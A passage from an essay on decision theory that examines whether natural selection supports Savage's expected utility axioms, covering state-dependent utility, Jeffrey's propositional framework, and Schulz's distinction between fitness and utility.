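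Selection cannot separate beliefs from wants in this case either, because it too acts on choices. A second farmer might have a taste for grain that never changes and give drought a probability of 1/2. She would make the same choices about grain as the first farmer, so if they chose only among plans for grain, she would leave just as many descendants. They would differ only in decisions about goods like the axe. The second farmer would be as willing to have an axe in a drought as in a normal year, although normal years are three times as common. The more kinds of goods people choose among, the stronger the case for accurate beliefs combined with tastes that change with need. Hunger makes tastes change in this way, so the creatures that do best are likely to violate Savage's assumption.

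### Redescribing the consequences

Savage could reply that "a sack of grain" is too coarse a description. If we divide it into "a sack of grain in a drought" and "a sack of grain in a normal year", each has a single value, and expected utility handles them correctly.

But this leaves Savage's proof without the constant acts it needs, which yield the same consequence in every state. As with Jones's holiday in the sun, no act can yield "a sack of grain in a drought" in a year without a drought, yet the farmer would have to rank this impossible result alongside ordinary ones. Gaifman and Liu distinguish ranking impossible results from considering the imaginary but possible choices that any theory of decision has to use. They object that Savage's proposals require a person to value physical impossibilities as if they were everyday events.

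Their own theorem, which needs only two constant acts of different value, helps somewhat. Suppose the weather doesn't affect how much she values an axe or a knife, and she prefers the axe. Her choices about which weather should win her the axe rather than the knife show that she gives drought a probability of 1/4. From this and her other choices, the observer can work out that grain is worth 3 to her in a drought and 1 otherwise, without anyone having to imagine a drought in a wet year.

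But if every consequence mentions the weather, no act has the same consequence in every state, and even this weaker theorem does not apply. The theorem needs at least two prizes whose descriptions fit every state. The observer also has to know that these prizes are worth the same to her in every state, and he can't learn this from her choices. If axes and knives were also three times as valuable in a drought, all her bets would be consistent with one another and would imply a probability of 1/2.

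### Letting utility depend on the state

Another repair is to change the formula. With state-dependent utility, the value of an act f is

EU(f) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × U(f(s), s).

Grain can now have one utility in a drought and another in a normal year without becoming two different consequences. But the farmer's choices no longer determine her probabilities. Each row of this table describes the same choices about grain.

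| Probability of drought | Utility of a sack in a drought | Utility of a sack otherwise | Value of each ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

Adding more goods does not help us infer probabilities from choices unless we can assume something about how the goods' values vary. If we double the probability of a state and halve the utility of everything in it, no choice changes. Savage's theorem yields a single probability because he assumed that utilities are constant across states. Anyone who gives up that assumption needs other evidence of what people believe. An observer could ask the farmer how likely a drought is, or compare her forecasts with the weather over many years. Savage would have thought this a loss, because he wanted to infer beliefs from choices alone.

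### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without separate acts, states and consequences. "There is a drought", "I am well fed" and "I plant maize" are all propositions, and a person has a probability and a desirability for each. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

U(X or Y) = (P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

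Suppose being well fed has a desirability of 1 in any year, while going hungry has a desirability of 0 in a normal year and −2 in a drought. Food therefore adds 1 in a normal year and 3 in a drought, as before. If hunger is equally common in both kinds of year, "I go hungry" has a desirability of 1/4 × (−2) + 3/4 × 0 = −0.5. But if the farmer goes hungry in 60% of droughts and only 10% of normal years, two thirds of her hungry years are droughts, and the desirability of "I go hungry" falls to −1.33. The theory allows hunger to be worse in one state than another and does not require a single fixed value for it.

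*The Logic of Decision* also avoids constant acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay comparing the two theories, explains that a person only has to consider propositions she thinks could be true, whereas Savage requires her to rank every imaginable act. She can also assign probabilities to her own acts, which Savage kept separate from the things people have beliefs about.

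However, Jeffrey's theory doesn't recover the farmer's beliefs about drought. Preferences alone generally don't determine a unique probability in his framework, according to a reply in the discussion below the essay. A unique probability requires a further condition, such as unlimited utilities or direct judgements about which of two events is more likely. His theory also allows an act to be evidence about the state. "I eat all my grain today" might be desirable news because people do so only when the harvest looks good, even though eating the grain doesn't improve the harvest. Some of Jeffrey's successors therefore keep his framework but judge acts by what they would cause.

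### Options she did not choose

Samuelson and Swinkels's steak example raises a different problem. The woman was happiest at home with no steak in sight, less happy eating one, and least happy leaving one on the table. If we describe the result of both staying at home and leaving the steak as "no steak", she prefers no steak to steak when she would have to hunt, but steak to no steak when it is on the table. Her preferences then violate Savage's postulates, which require a single ranking of the two.

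If we distinguish "no steak in sight" from "a steak left uneaten", her ranking is consistent. The distinction is reasonable because leaving the steak feels different to her. We can also test it by letting her choose a room in advance. If she would rather sit in a room with no steak than in one with a steak she could leave uneaten, the availability of the steak matters to her.

"A steak left uneaten" is an awkward consequence for Savage's theory, which requires that some act produce each consequence in every state. No act can do that here, because an agent can't leave a steak uneaten in a state where she has no chance to eat it. In Jeffrey's framework, "there is a steak in front of me and I leave it" is just another proposition.

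However, we could use the same method to excuse any choice. Suppose a man picks fish over berries, berries over roots, and roots over fish. His choices run in a circle, which Savage's first postulate forbids. But if we treat fish when the alternative is berries as a different consequence from fish when the alternative is roots, his choices no longer form a circle. If we did this for every pair of options, no set of choices between pairs could count against the theory.

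The rescue is more convincing if we have grounds other than the choices themselves for deciding which distinctions to allow. Samuelson and Swinkels's model provides some. In their account, an unchosen steak matters only if it stimulates the senses. If so, covering a dish or moving it out of smelling range will make it easier to refuse, a prediction that could turn out to be false. Adding other people's results to the consequences of a shared risk can be tested similarly, as in the laser experiment. So evolved preferences need not break Savage's axioms, but we learn very little from saying that people satisfy the axioms unless we have a rule for describing consequences.

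### Why fitness is not the same as utility

If utility were a person's estimate of her fitness, evolution might provide a foundation for Savage's whole theory. William Cooper took this approach in a 1987 article subtitled "A biological derivation of the Savage axioms". Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, argues that the connection holds only in some cases. He accepts that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order, since creatures that want what is good for them are more likely to do it. His objection concerns cases where the values themselves change.

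Prairie dogs that live with extreme temperatures could evolve to tolerate them better, or they could dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier. Biologists can compare these solutions because fitness is an expected number of offspring in both cases. Now suppose a woman wants a new car but talks herself into preferring her old one. We can't use expected utility theory to determine whether she has gained, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. If we give her old car a utility of 4 before the change, we could write its utility afterwards as 8 or, in a different unit, as 0.8.

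Schulz traces the difference to what the two numbers represent. A difference in fitness always means a difference in the tendency to have offspring, whereas a difference in utility might reflect pleasure in one case and moral commitment in another. We could add a rule for comparing utilities before and after a change, such as setting the best option to 1 and the worst to 0, but Schulz thinks such rules suit some cases better than others and that sometimes no rule is plausible. He also notes that selection improves a trait in small steps and can stop at a solution that is better only than its close neighbours, whereas an agent in economic theory picks the best option available.

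The models in which selection determines a person's tastes mostly avoid the problem of comparison, because they rank tastes by how many offspring they lead to rather than by how satisfied they make people. The model of adaptive utility is more vulnerable to the problem, because it compares a person's utility before and after her scale has shifted. This works only if utility is a physical quantity, such as a rate of firing in the brain, that means the same thing at both times. Schulz's point about small steps applies more widely, since most of the models are solved for the best possible taste, which selection may not have reached.

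### Explaining a preference and justifying it

Schulz notes that economists may take a theory of choice to describe how people decide, use it only to predict what they will choose, or treat it as a standard that rational choices should meet. The evolutionary models are relevant to description and prediction, whereas Savage cared mainly about the standard.

Selection may have favoured people who maximised expected offspring when risks were independent, but that gives a woman who doesn't want children no reason to do the same. Any reason she has to satisfy Savage's postulates must come from her own aims, such as avoiding a series of trades that is certain to lose money. The evolutionary origin of a want doesn't make it irrational either. She can enjoy dinner for its own sake even if her ancestors came to enjoy it because it helped them have children, and under Savage's theory she doesn't need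 to justify the enjoyment.

The same is true of shared risk. If a fisher turns down a gamble because the whole village would share the result, the explanation may be that such gambles slowed the growth of her ancestors' population. But her own chances are the same as if she gambled alone, so this is not a reason for her to turn it down unless she cares about her share of some future population. She may have other reasons, such as that nobody could lend her food if every catch failed.

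Learning where a belief came from can matter more. Suppose the farmer who gives drought a probability of 1/2 discovers that she inherited this belief because it made her ancestors store grain. The belief may have helped them, but that is no evidence that droughts are so common, and if the weather records show one year in four, she should lower her probability. The farmer who always gave drought a probability of 1/4, but values grain in a drought more than the first farmer does, has no mistake to correct, even though both stored the same amount.
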